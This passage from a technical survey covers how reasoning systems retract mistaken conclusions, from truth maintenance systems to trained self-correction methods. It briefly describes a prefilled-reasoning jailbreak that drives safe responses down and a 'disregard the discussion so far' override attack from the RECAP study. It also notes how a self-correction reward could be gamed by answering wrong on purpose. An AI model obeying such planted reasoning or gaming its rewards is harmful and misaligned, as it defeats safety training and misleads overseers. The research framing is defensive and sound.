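In the hall example, suppose E1 comes in while the current support of S6 depends on the £618 total. The system sets aside A1, S1, S2, S5 and S6, and never visits S3 or S4. A1 goes out, and then S1, S2 and S5 go out because each has lost its only justification. S6 has also lost a justification, but its justification from the quote is valid, so S6 stays in with the quote as its current support. This is the correct outcome for the hall problem, and the system reaches it without ranking beliefs or searching through possible worlds.

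The procedure is fast when every justification is monotonic. Doyle puts the worst-case running time at the cube of the number of beliefs that the justifications mention, with typical cases taking much less. Non-monotonic justifications can make the running time exponential, because the system may have to choose among labellings. His program only approximates the legal labelling that changes the fewest labels, since finding that labelling quickly is hard.

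### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

Relabelling deals with an error that the model has already located, but often the model has detected only that two of its beliefs clash, as when the tile shop's price of £540 contradicts S2. The truth maintenance system treats both prices as symbols without meaning, so the reasoner has to flag the clash by adding a contradiction node with the two prices on its in-list. Later systems also need such a signal. The reasoning system SNePS, which Johnson and Shapiro (2000) set out to extend in *Implementing Integrity Constraints in an Existing Belief Revision System*, starts revising when an explicit contradiction enters its beliefs.

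Dependency-directed backtracking then traces the contradiction back through the current supports. The contradiction rests on the shop's price and S2. S2 rests on S1, on the price per square metre, and on A2, the assumption that the model multiplied correctly in S2. S1 rests on the measurements and A1. In Doyle's system an assumption is any node whose current support has a non-empty out-list, so the procedure stops with two assumptions that could be wrong, A1 and A2.

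The system picks one assumption as the culprit and defeats it by supplying a reason for something on its out-list. If it picks A1, it adds a justification for E1 with the shop's price, the price per square metre, the measurements and A2 on the in-list. This means that if all of those are right, the error must be in S1. Relabelling then marks A1, S1, S2 and S5 as out, which removes the contradiction.

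Nothing in the record shows that A1 is more likely to be wrong than A2. Doyle likens the way the backtracker sorts assumptions to calculating an entrenchment ordering, so choosing between the two assumptions requires a judgement about which to trust more, much as it does in AGM revision. The record does reduce the number of steps to check. The skirting and the addition had no part in the clash, so the model can recheck two multiplications and leave the other four steps alone.

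The procedure never retracts a premise, a node the reasoner has entered as settled, so someone has to decide in advance which claims are open to doubt. If a contradiction rests on premises alone, Doyle's system leaves it in place. A model that had entered the 170 as a premise could not withdraw it this way, even if the shop's price was clear evidence against it.

After a failure, the system also records the combination of assumptions that led to it, here {A1, A2}, which is called a nogood. The program then skips any new set of assumptions that contains a nogood. de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, shows the savings on a contrived problem. Each of x, y and z is 0 or 1, and a, b and c are the factorials of x + 100,000, y + 100,000 and z + 100,000. The program must find values that make a differ from b and b differ from c. Trying all eight combinations separately takes 24 factorial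 calculations. Chronological backtracking takes 14, because it keeps the value of a while it varies y and z. Only six of the calculations are distinct, and a program that records dependencies needs to do each only once. Nogoods save further work, because if y = 0 and z = 0 fail together when x is 0, the program can skip that pair when x is 1.

Modern constraint solvers and SAT solvers use closely related techniques. A solver that uses backjumping returns from a dead end to the most recent choice that contributed to it, skipping later choices that did not. With clause learning, the solver also records which clause forced each value. When a clause fails, the solver traces the forced values back to a combination that led to the failure and adds a new clause forbidding that combination. The nogood {A1, A2} corresponds to the clause ¬A1 ∨ ¬A2.

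Two differences matter for retraction. First, backjumping uses the record only to decide where to go back to, so it still loses unrelated work, like the eastern states in Ginsberg's map. Second, a solver never has to retract a learned clause, because the clause follows from a problem that stays fixed while the solver works, but a reasoning model may have to retract a nogood. Its nogood {A1, A2} depends on the shop's price, so if the shop misread its price list, the model has to retract the nogood too.

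### Keeping several sets of assumptions in play

Doyle's system keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time. If two assumptions conflict, it works with one or the other and cannot directly compare the results. De Kleer encountered this limitation in programs for troubleshooting electronic circuits, which assume that each component works and then must compare several incompatible diagnoses. His assumption-based truth maintenance system, or ATMS, drops the requirement that all current beliefs be consistent. Instead of labeling each node in or out, it records the assumptions under which the node holds.

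An environment is a set of assumptions. The label of a node is a list of environments from which the node follows, given the justifications so far, and the system keeps every label in a standard form:

- Consistent: no environment in the label contains a nogood.
- Sound: the node follows from each environment in the label.
- Complete: any consistent set of assumptions from which the node follows contains at least one environment in the label.
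- Minimal: no environment in the label contains another.

The program checks whether a node holds under a given set of assumptions by looking in the node's label for an environment that is a subset of that set. It can therefore switch to another set of assumptions without relabelling anything.

The system builds the label of a conclusion from the labels of its premises. It merges one environment from each premise, in every possible combination, and discards any result that contains a nogood or another result. In de Kleer's example, "x + y = 1" holds under {A, B} or {B, C, D}, "x = 1" holds under {A, C} or {D, E}, and {A, B, E} is a nogood. The conclusion "y = 0" has four candidate environments. The system discards {A, B, D, E}, which contains the nogood, and {A, B, C, D}, which contains {A, B, C}. This leaves {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E} as the label.

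For the hall, let A1 to A6 be the assumptions that the model carried out steps S1 to S6 correctly, and let Q be the assumption that the quote holds. The measurements and unit prices are premises, so they don't appear in the labels.

| Step | Justified by | Label | Label once A1 is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: area 170 | Measurements, A1 | {A1} | None |
| S2: tiles £510 | S1, tile price, A2 | {A1, A2} | None |
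| S3: perimeter 54 m | Measurements, A3 | {A3} | {A3} |
| S4: skirting £108 | S3, skirting price, A4 | {A3, A4} | {A3, A4} |
| S5: total £618 | S2, S4, A5 | {A1, A2, A3, A4, A5} | None |
| S6: under £700 | S5 and A6, or Q alone | {A1, A2, A3, A4, A5, A6} or {Q} | {Q} |

To rule out A1, the system records {A1} as a nogood and deletes every environment that contains A1. A node with no environments left does not hold under any consistent set of assumptions. S6 keeps its environment {Q}. When the model adds the corrected area, tile cost and total, with new assumptions for these steps, S6 gains a second environment.

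If the model knows only that the shop's price contradicts S2, the nogood is {A1, A2}. S2, S5 and the long environment of S6 disappear, but S1 keeps its label {A1} because the area could still be right. If the model then redoes the multiplication in S2 and confirms that 170 × 3 is 510, it can enter A2 as a premise, which shrinks the nogood to {A1} and removes S1 as well. The model has then traced the error to A1 by rechecking only the multiplication, which was correct.

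With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, so storage can become a problem. De Kleer's system avoids building most of them by storing only the minimal ones. He considered it practical for a thousand assumptions because, he argued, most inconsistencies show up in small sets and it is hard to construct a problem that forces the system to consider every environment. However, DeCoste (1991) reported that ordinary ATMS labels tend to grow combinatorially as problems become more complex, and proposed compressing a whole label into a single assumption, which makes queries somewhat slower.

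Labels grow when claims have alternative support. A conclusion that rests on 20 intermediate results, each with one derivation, has a label with a single environment. If the model confirms each result by a second, independent method, the conclusion holds under any choice of one method per result, which gives 2²⁰ environments, or just over a million. The record of justifications for those results only doubles, from 20 entries to 40. *Structure-Driven Algorithms for Truth Maintenance* (Dechter and Dechter, 1994) shows that even on singly connected structures, which have at most one path between any two points, the tasks of an ATMS take exponential time, though with a smaller exponent, while those of a justification-based system take time linear in the size of the knowledge base. De Kleer recommends his own system for problems where all the solutions are needed, and says that conventional ones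 are geared to finding one. A model working towards one answer along one trace is closer to the conventional case.

### Bringing conclusions back

When the shop rings back to say that the tiles do cost £510, a record of reasons settles what the eight AGM postulates left open. In Doyle's system, the only justification for E1 had the shop's first price on its in-list, so E1 goes out when that price does. A1 then comes back in, followed by S1, S2 and S5. The model doesn't have to repeat any of the arithmetic, because a node that goes out keeps its justifications on file. The area is still wrong, but the model no longer has evidence of that.

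How easily an ATMS can reinstate a conclusion depends on how the reasoner entered the shop's price. If it entered the price as a premise, {A1, A2} is a nogood, and withdrawing the price means withdrawing the nogood. De Kleer warns that this can take enormous work, because the system has to restore any more specific nogoods it had discarded as redundant, and the change may affect every label. He recommends attaching an extra assumption to any justification the reasoner might want to retract. If H is the assumption that the shop gave the right price, the nogood is {A1, A2, H}, and S2 keeps its label {A1, A2} throughout. When the shop rings back, the model only has to rule out H.

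A system can restore only what it has already derived. If the first call had come straight after S2, the model would have dropped the £510 before adding up the total. The second call would then restore S1 and S2, but there would be no S5 to restore. The problem solver would have to detect that S5 was missing and continue from there without repeating the steps it already had. De Kleer calls this the unouting problem. He reviews four ways of handling it, from letting a line of reasoning finish even though it will be discarded to restarting from scratch with the results that took the most computation cached, and finds none of them completely satisfactory. His own remedy lets the truth maintenance system control the order of work, so that the problem solver never draws the same inference twice.

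The same question arises for beliefs that the reasoner did not derive from others. In *Dependency-Directed Reconsideration*, Johnson and Shapiro study belief bases in which the reasoner removes a belief only to end a contradiction. They hold that if a reasoner needs a reason to drop a belief, it also needs one to keep the belief out. Their example is a variant of the Cleopatra case. A reasoner believes that she had a son and that she had a daughter. A more trusted source tells it that she had no children, so it drops both beliefs. A source that it trusts even more then says that she had a child, so it drops "no children". It is left with only the belief that she had a son or a daughter. If the two reports had come in the opposite order, the reasoner would have rejected "no children" on arrival and kept both the son and the daughter.

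Reconsideration removes this effect of order. The reasoner keeps every basic belief it has ever held, the nogoods among them, and a ranking of the beliefs by preference. If the beliefs are p₁, …, pₙ from strongest to weakest, pᵢ is worth 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ, and the best base is the consistent set with the highest total value. Each belief is worth more than all the weaker ones combined, so the reasoner never gives up a strong belief to save any number of weaker ones.

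Searching all the old beliefs for the best base would be slow, so Johnson and Shapiro's algorithm uses the nogoods to find which beliefs to reconsider. When a belief leaves the base, the program looks up the nogoods that contain it and queues the weaker beliefs it had kept out. The program then considers the strongest queued belief first. A belief can return if it causes no contradiction, or if the program can resolve any contradiction by removing still weaker beliefs, which then go through the same process. In the example, dropping "no children" puts the son and the daughter in the queue, and both return. Each pass leaves the base at least as good as before, so the program can stop early with a usable result. If it runs to the end, it reaches the best base.

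Here the reasoner should restore its beliefs about the son and the daughter, because it dropped them in favor of a claim it has since rejected. The Recovery postulate also required restoring them in the original Cleopatra case, but that was a mistake because they had lost their only source, a novel. The belief set looks the same in both cases, so the reasoner can tell the cases apart only if it recorded why it dropped the beliefs. The method still needs a ranking that picks out one weakest belief in each nogood. Johnson and Shapiro assume a complete ordering for their proofs and concede that this is unrealistic in practice.

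### Should a reasoner have to remember its reasons?

Philosophers call the policy behind truth maintenance the foundations approach, because every derived belief must trace back to beliefs that need no further support. The coherence approach allows any belief that fits with the others, wherever it came from. AGM theory is its usual formal example. Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), and Gärdenfors, in a 1990 article, both preferred coherence. Doyle's 1992 paper sets out their objections to the foundations approach and answers them.

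Both men appeal to psychology. Experiments have found that people seldom remember the reasons for their beliefs, and often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. Doyle replies that the designer of a reasoning program wants it to be useful, and may be glad if it reasons differently from people. This reply seems right about what a model should retract, since people's failure to retract enough is no reason to build machines with the same fault. Doyle adds that a system may record reasons without always acting on them, and some of his later designs consult the record only when it is convenient.

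Harman's other objection concerns conservatism, the principle that a reasoner may go on believing something until it has a special reason to stop. The foundations approach appears to reject this, as it drops a belief once the reasons for it have gone. Doyle answers that a truth maintenance system can adopt Harman's principle by giving each belief α an extra justification as soon as it comes in:

({ }, {"α has been directly challenged"}, α).

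This does show that the machinery is neutral between the two policies. But under Harman's principle, the £510 and the £618 would both stay in the trace after S1 is withdrawn, because nobody has directly challenged them, only the area. Conservatism in Gärdenfors's sense, which means minimal change, avoids this problem, and Doyle's system already aims for it when it chooses the nearest legal labelling.

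Gärdenfors's main objection is that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs," and that the effort is rarely worthwhile because a reasoner seldom has to withdraw a justification. Doyle replies that Gärdenfors doesn't analyze how much work either approach takes. Updating beliefs from monotonic reasons takes at worst cubic time. Revising by a fixed entrenchment ordering can take time exponential in the size of the belief base, and if the ordering is to reflect which beliefs support which, the reasoner must also update it after every new inference.

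Doyle's argument about the work of updating is stronger than Gärdenfors's, but his figures assume that a record of reasons already exists. A rule-based program like Stallman and Sussman's produces one as a by-product, because each step applies an identifiable rule to identifiable facts. People don't, and neither do language models writing prose, so Gärdenfors's worry about the burden of keeping track still has some force for them. How often the record is useful also depends on the reasoner. People may rarely withdraw settled beliefs, but a trace in which a model tries out methods and abandons them will contain many more withdrawals.

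The last objection is that a record of reasons is superfluous, because the entrenchment ordering already contains them. Gärdenfors considers a definition from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, on which α is a reason for β if withdrawing α would make the reasoner withdraw β too. Gärdenfors admits that this allows circles, in which α is a reason for β, β for γ, and γ for α. Doyle adds that the definition fails when a belief has more than one reason. In the hall example, S6 is supported by both the £618 total and the quote. Withdrawing either one leaves S6 supported by the other, so by Spohn's definition neither is a reason for S6. A model relying on this definition would therefore miss the remaining support that should let it keep S6.

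Despite these replies, Doyle thinks that the foundations approach differs less from its rival than advocates of either had supposed. Both approaches try to change as little as possible, must give up full logical closure and consistency to be practical, and let the reasoner change which beliefs it treats as basic. The remaining difference is whether the reasoner should store reasons and compute a ranking from them, or store a ranking and derive reasons from it. Doyle favours storing reasons, mainly because new information usually arrives in that form. When a reasoner draws an inference, it can record the premises at once, whereas fitting the conclusion into a complete ranking means comparing it with everything else.

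The two camps continued to work largely separately, and Shapiro's *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (1998) still describes two separate literatures. A year later, *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) cast doubt on whether AGM theory had ever been a good model of coherence. It proves that four theses commonly associated with coherentism are incompatible with representing a reasoner's beliefs as a logically closed set, and traces the problem to ignoring the difference between derived and underived beliefs. The paper suggests that, for justification, coherence matters only among the underived beliefs. A coherentist who accepts this can still retract a derived belief when it loses its support.

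## Backtracking as a learned skill: training models to correct themselves

A truth maintenance system needs a record of the reasons for each conclusion, which a language model writing prose does not produce. Trained backtracking does not need this record, because developers have the model practice recovering from mistakes until it learns when to go back and which conclusions to retract.

Training may help a model decide which belief to give up, the hardest choice and one that both formal theories leave to somebody else. AGM revision needs a ranking of beliefs from outside the logic, and Doyle's backtracker would narrow the error in the hall example to two multiplications but could not identify the wrong one. A model that has practised on many thousands of problems may have learned which kinds of step tend to fail, without anyone having to write a ranking. The links between steps may not need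 writing down either, since anyone who rereads "170 × 3 = 510" can tell where the 510 came from. And if some way of retracting leads to wrong answers, reinforcement learning will make it rarer without anyone having to identify the flaw.

### Training a better second answer

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models frequently failed to improve on reasoning tasks when prompted to review their answers without outside feedback. Newer models do better, but not on every task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026), five models answered questions and then revised their answers unaided. On satisfiability problems, where a model can check a proposed solution clause by clause, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of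 the problems. Results were worse on multiple-choice reasoning questions, where Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

Those results came from prompting alone. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained the skill with a method called SCoRe. The model answers a question, reads a prompt warning that its solution may contain an error, and answers again. A model trained this way tends to keep its second answer close to its first, so it doesn't learn to correct errors. To prevent this, SCoRe's first stage rewards only the second answer and penalizes the model if its first answer strays far from what the original model would have written. Because the model can't raise its score by improving its first answer, it has to learn to fix that answer's errors on the second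 attempt.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which retrained SCoRe as a baseline, gives the details of its own version. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are correct and 0 otherwise. The second answer earns

r₂ + 10 (r₂ − r₁).

The model receives a reward of 11 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for leaving a wrong answer wrong, and −10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The bonus for correction applies only to the second answer, because if the first answer shared it, the model could increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose.

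SCoRe grades only final answers, so a model that starts again from scratch can still earn full marks.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, learned to backtrack during reinforcement learning, so it needed no separate correction prompt. Cai and colleagues got weaker results when they tried pure reinforcement learning on a much smaller model, with 3 billion parameters. On most of their eight puzzle tasks the model learned to write solutions without backtracking, and on Sudoku it made almost no progress. It did backtrack on Countdown, where the task is to reach a target by doing arithmetic with given numbers, but its corrections were often "lazy", redoing the whole calculation instead of finding the faulty step. Such laziness is to be expected, because a reward for the final answer gives a model no reason to be selective about what it discards.

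### Training on searches written out as text

Another approach is to train the model on examples of recovery. In *Stream of Search* (2024), Gandhi and colleagues wrote out depth-first and breadth-first searches as text and trained a model on them. In *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025), Yang, Zhu and colleagues used training examples that contain the start of a correct solution, a wrong step, and a signal to go back one step. The model can repeat the signal to go back further. This training, called self-backtracking, improved reasoning performance by more than 40% over ordinary fine-tuning.

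Open-source imitations of reasoning models had started from models that already reasoned well, so it was unclear whether training could teach models to reflect and backtrack if they didn't already do so. *ASTRO* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tried to do this by turning the records of a tree search into prose, including reflections and returns to earlier points.

It was unclear from the start how much these methods add to a model's abilities. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reviewed the public evidence in January 2025 and concluded that search inside the trace makes a model considerably more efficient, but found only weak evidence that it lets a model solve new classes of problems. With a large enough budget, sampling many answers and taking a majority vote could do better. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared backtracking with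 independent parallel attempts on Countdown and Sudoku and found that neither was always better. Models trained on detailed search records can also pick up the habits of the program that produced the records, and they write at excessive length. Reinforcement learning afterwards helped, and some models then found efficient strategies of their own.

Cai and colleagues tested how many wrong turns the training examples should contain. For Countdown and Sudoku, they took correct solutions from a search program and inserted a fixed number of wrong turns, each ending with a return to the last sound decision point. For Arc 1D, which asks for the rule that transforms one row of cells into another, a wrong turn is an incorrect rule tried first. They fine-tuned a model on these examples, then applied reinforcement learning. The table gives the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solved almost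 none of these problems before this training.

| Detours in each training example | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| One | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

Harder search problems need more backtracking in the training data, but on an easy task it slightly hurts performance. The two Sudoku scores of zero suggest that training is unstable, since two other models trained with the same numbers of detours scored between 20% and 28%. On some tasks, training on solutions that ended in the wrong answer still helped prepare the model for reinforcement learning, so part of the benefit may come from learning the form of a reasoning trace.

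### The Diligent Learner and where to go back to

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, gave trained backtracking a theory. They call their model of learning the Diligent Learner, and it separates finding a solution from checking one, which is often much easier. It rests on two assumptions about the model's behaviour:

- Whenever the chain so far can still lead to a solution, the model has at least some fixed chance, γ, of writing a correct next step.
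- When a branch turns out to be wrong, the model returns to the longest prefix that can still be completed, where a prefix is an unbroken run of steps from the start of the chain.

Under these assumptions, a depth-first search with learned backtracking avoids the exponential growth in computation that makes simpler methods impractical. As a rough example, if a solution needs 20 steps and γ is 0.5, the chance of writing it without an error is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If the model instead notices each wrong step at once and tries again, it needs two attempts per step on average, or 40 in all. If each wrong branch runs on for three steps before it fails, the total rises to only 80 steps.

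These savings depend on going back to the right place. If a model doesn't go back far enough, the mistake stays in the prefix and every new attempt will fail. The model in *KG-Reasoner* (Wang and Yu, 2026) answers questions by following links in a database of facts. When it detects an error, it returns to the parent of the current entry and looks for an alternative, then to that entry's parent, and so on. This eventually reaches the mistake, but it can be slow. If the wrong choice lies four levels above the dead ends and each level offers three options, there may be 3⁴ = 81 dead ends to rule out first. A model that goes back too far reaches a sound prefix, but it has to write good steps again, which takes an average of 1/γ attempts per step.

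The first assumption may not hold either. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, measured γ on a task in which the model reconstructs a logic circuit and each step is harder than the last. For small models, γ fell faster than linearly as the chain grew longer. Frontier models only partly avoided this decline. If γ keeps falling with length, the computation needed for a long solution grows much faster than the calculation above implies.

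### Pyligent: learning from branches that failed

*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) turned the theory into a training method called Pyligent. At each turn, the model can continue with another step, finish with an answer, or backtrack to a numbered earlier step and give a reason.

Training begins with correct solutions, which teach the model the format and give it some chance of writing a valid next step. The model then generates its own continuations from various points in a solution, and a validator program checks them against the rules of the task. The results form a tree of valid and invalid branches. If a branch leaves a valid path after step i and later breaks a rule, it becomes a training example in which the right action is to backtrack to step i. Valid branches become examples of continuing or finishing. The process repeats with starting points further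 and further from the end of the solution, so the model learns short recoveries before long ones.

When the trained model backtracks, the surrounding program deletes everything after the chosen step. Deletion alone can lead the model to repeat its mistake, because the remaining text contains no record of it. The program therefore replaces the failed branch with a short summary that gives the branch's first step, the step where it failed and the reason for the failure. The model also practises continuing from such summaries during training.

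The main test was a maze-like task on hidden graphs. The model had to get from a start to a goal but could see only the moves available from its current position, so a legal move could lead to a dead end several moves later. The other tasks were 4 × 4 Sudoku, with and without a written reason for each entry, and Blocksworld, a planning problem about restacking blocks. The model for the hidden graphs had 0.6 billion parameters, and the model for the other tasks had 4 billion.

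| Task | Original model | Trained on correct solutions only | Pyligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden graphs | 0.0% | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 11% | 65% | 82% |
| Sudoku, expert | 0% | 48% | 66% |
| Sudoku with written reasons, mixed | 8% | 31% | 58% |
| Sudoku with written reasons, expert | 0% | 20% | 34% |
| Blocksworld | 0.0% | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The hidden graphs provide the clearest evidence that a model can learn to recover. The Pyligent model backtracked about twice per problem and needed 11 actions on average, compared with 24 for the model trained only on correct solutions. Of its backtracks, 47.7% went exactly to the last good step before the mistake. Others went to an earlier step without repairing the branch. Only about 11% of the runs with at least one such backtrack reached the goal, and all of those later made a better backtrack.

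Most of Pyligent's gain on Blocksworld must have come from something other than backtracking, perhaps from the valid plans that the model found while exploring. Pyligent succeeded where the comparison model failed on 25.2% of all tasks, but only a little over 11% of those successes, or about 3% of all tasks, involved a backtrack. Backtracking mattered more as the plans got longer. At 28 actions, about half of the successes involved it, though there were few successes of that length.

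On Sudoku, leaving a summary behind notably improved results. With extra training on failed branches, the model chose better places to return to but usually solved fewer puzzles. Knowing where to resume is evidently a different skill from knowing what to write next. Beresnev and colleagues also caution that they used small models and tasks with exact validators. In most real problems, no program can determine for certain that a step is wrong.

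### What a prefix cannot keep

In the hall example, going back to the longest sound prefix has the same drawback as any cut at S1, since it discards the perimeter, the skirting and the budget verdict along with the mistake. This would still count as a perfect backtrack under Pyligent's grading.

Better training cannot prevent this loss of correct steps, because it comes from the actions available to the model. Keeping or dropping each of six steps gives 64 possible sets, and cutting the trace at some point can produce only seven of them. The correct set, S3, S4 and S6, is not one of the seven. Pyligent's summary would not preserve these steps either, because it would mention the wrong area and the last step of the abandoned branch, but not the 54 m or the £108. A longer summary could list those figures, but its writer would have to know that they do not depend on the area, which is the information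 a truth maintenance system stores.

Pyligent's best result also comes from the task where this limitation does no harm. In a hidden graph, each move starts where the previous one ended, so everything after a wrong turn depends on it. In Sudoku, however, removing a mistake in one corner also removes any correct digits the model later entered in another.

A model that backtracks in words, as DeepSeek-R1 does, can keep more than a prefix of its work. Its old text remains, so it can write that the perimeter is still 54 m and continue from there. But the 170, the £510 and the £618 also remain, so the model can under-retract. The next section covers whether it is better to delete the old text.

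### Practice on single steps and on bad starts

A model presumably needs practice at withdrawing some steps while keeping others. Two methods from August 2026 train models to correct themselves inside the trace, but neither provides quite that kind of practice.

The method in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) works in two stages. The model first learns to prefer a correct next step to an incorrect one. It then sees solutions that already contain a wrong step and learns to prefer a continuation that flags and fixes the error, c, to one that carries on regardless, w. The training loss for each example is

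−log σ( β [ log (π(c) / π₀(c)) − log (π(w) / π₀(w)) ] ),

where π is the probability that the model gives to a continuation, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour c over w more strongly than the frozen copy does.

Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the new method raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points on the MATH benchmark and 0.7 on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. Adding a stronger model's explanation of each error raised the gains slightly, to 1.4 and 0.9. With the same underlying model, the new method flagged fewer wrong steps than a rival method (33.2% versus 54.6%) but scored higher on MATH (51.0% versus 48.7%).

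The model learns to correct an error immediately, before it has drawn any conclusions from it. In the hall example, it would read "the area is 170 square metres" and learn to write a correction instead of "the tiles cost £510". It therefore gets no practice at withdrawing the £510 or the £618.

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents RECAP, a method that starts from errors that have already continued for some time. Peng and colleagues first showed that models readily continue a bad line of reasoning. They gave several models harmful requests and began each reasoning trace with 200 words from a less safe model. The share of safe responses from one 32-billion-parameter model fell from 72% to 35%. They saw the same weakness when they planted flawed reasoning in mathematics problems.

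RECAP plants flawed starts in a model's reasoning during training. Some harmful requests come with reasoning that favours complying, and some innocent ones with reasoning that favours refusing. The reward depends only on the final response, and the training updates leave out the planted text, so the model earns a high reward only by overriding it. On harmful requests with a planted start, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way responded safely 98.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% after the same reinforcement learning without planted starts. When an attacker told the model to disregard the discussion so far and planted the bad reasoning again, for three rounds in all, it still responded safely 97.4% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the model trained without planted starts.

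Planting bad opening reasoning in half of the safety prompts worked best. When all of them had a bad start, the model did not learn to begin well by itself. Planting sound opening reasoning was worse than planting none, since the model could follow it to a reward.

This is strong evidence that training can weaken the influence of earlier text. But a model given a planted argument for helping with a crime can reject all of it, and the experiment doesn't penalise it for rejecting something true. Mathematics is harder in this respect. Peng and colleagues planted no flawed mathematics during training and left the question to future work. They noted that many lines of reasoning can lead to a right or a wrong solution, so it is unclear which flawed ones would be worth training on.

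### Rewards that follow the dependencies

A reward can take account of which steps rest on which, even if the model never writes this down. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, divide a task into conditions and record which of them presuppose others. In a shopping task, the right size and scent presuppose the right type of product, while the price limit stands alone. After each attempt, another language model reads the record and marks where the agent verified a condition, broke one or repaired one. A fixed formula then measures progress:

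Φ = (1/M) Σ Sᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = e^(−λdᵢ).

M is the number of conditions, and Sᵢ is 1 if condition i currently counts as verified and 0 if not. The distance dᵢ is the number of links between condition i and the nearest broken condition it depends on, and λ sets how steeply credit falls off. If condition i depends on no broken condition, wᵢ is 1. The reward for a step is the change in Φ, scaled and capped.

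If the annotating model marks S1, S2 and S5 as broken in the hall example, with λ = 1, then S3 and S4 keep full credit. S6 is one link below S5, so it gets e⁻¹, or 0.37, and Φ is (1 + 1 + 0.37)/6 = 0.39. Correcting the area raises Φ by 0.17, and so does correcting the tile cost. Correcting the total raises it by 0.27, because this also restores full credit to S6. A model that corrects only the area earns less than a third of the available reward. Announcing a repair does not raise Φ, because a condition counts again only after the agent has verified it afresh.

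The example also shows two weaknesses in the method. First, if the annotating model had marked only S1 as broken, correcting the area would have restored full credit to the £510 and the £618, and training would have rewarded under-retraction. This is less of a danger in shopping, where a size chosen for the wrong product may well suit the right one. Second, S6 should not have lost credit, because the quote supports it. The method's links represent requirements, so they cannot represent a case where either of two supports would be enough.

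In experiments the method did well, particularly on tasks with independent parts. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 96.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% when trained the same way without the new reward. When Chen and colleagues replaced the graph with a simple chain, in which each condition depends on the one before, success on the shopping benchmark WebShop fell from 63.2% to 49.0%. A reward based on the prefix before the first error helped on ALFWorld, where the goals form chains, but hurt performance on WebShop and on a set of research questions. These results bear directly on the argument for doing without a record, because the model learned more when its training reward was based on one, even though the finished model doesn't use it.

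The evidence is weaker for reasoning in the strict sense. On competition mathematics with a Python interpreter, the new reward raised average accuracy from 61.7% to 63.6% when added to one training method but lowered it slightly when added to another. Both changes were small compared with the random variation of about five points in each score. Without tools, the models scored less than a point higher after training than before. In those runs, under 4% of the steps that received any credit received negative credit, so the runs hardly tested the repair of errors.

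*The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes a different signal, using a process reward model, which estimates the probability that the solution so far contains an error. Such models are normally built on the assumption that every stage after an error inherits it, which is false if the solver can backtrack. The paper instead rebuilds the graph of conclusions after each step, leaving out whatever the solver has retracted, and scores only what remains. If the estimated probability of error falls, the step was an improvement. A model that corrected the area but kept the £618 would still have an error in its graph, so its score should stay poor until it retracted the £618 too.

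The paper does not test this idea. If the score were used alone, a model would lose nothing by discarding the £108 along with the £510, because removing a sound conclusion can never introduce an error. A trace from which the model had withdrawn everything would score as well as a perfect one.

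## Removing the mistake from the model's context

A model that corrects itself in words leaves the 170, the £510 and the £618 in its context. On the strictest view, this only adds a rival claim and retracts nothing. The model must then prefer the new claim at every later token, and a single lapse can bring the old figure back. Models do lapse. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs and found that they questioned the wrong belief behind a failure in 89.4% of attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%. If the old figure is erased, the model no longer has to choose between the two.

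### Two routes from a mistake to later tokens

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer the model computes three vectors for every token i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then gathers information from the text so far by adding up the values, each with a weight:

Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ over all j ≤ i, where wᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) and the weights sum to 1.

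Token i attends more to token j when wᵢⱼ is larger. Attention is causal, meaning the sum stops at i and a token never draws on later ones. The keys and values of old tokens therefore stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value (KV) cache and reuses them for each new token.

This design limits what a written correction can do. An exponential is never zero, so S1 keeps some weight, though perhaps very little, however firmly the model later rejects it. A bigger obstacle is that the correction comes after S2 to S6, so it cannot change the keys and values the model has already stored for them.

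*KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes by which an unwanted passage affects later text. A new token can attend to the passage itself, or to a token in between whose stored states the model computed while attending to the passage. When the model adds up the total for the hall, it can pick up the wrong area from "170" or from the states stored for "£510". Even the states stored for "54 m" may contain some information about the 170, although the perimeter does not depend on the area.

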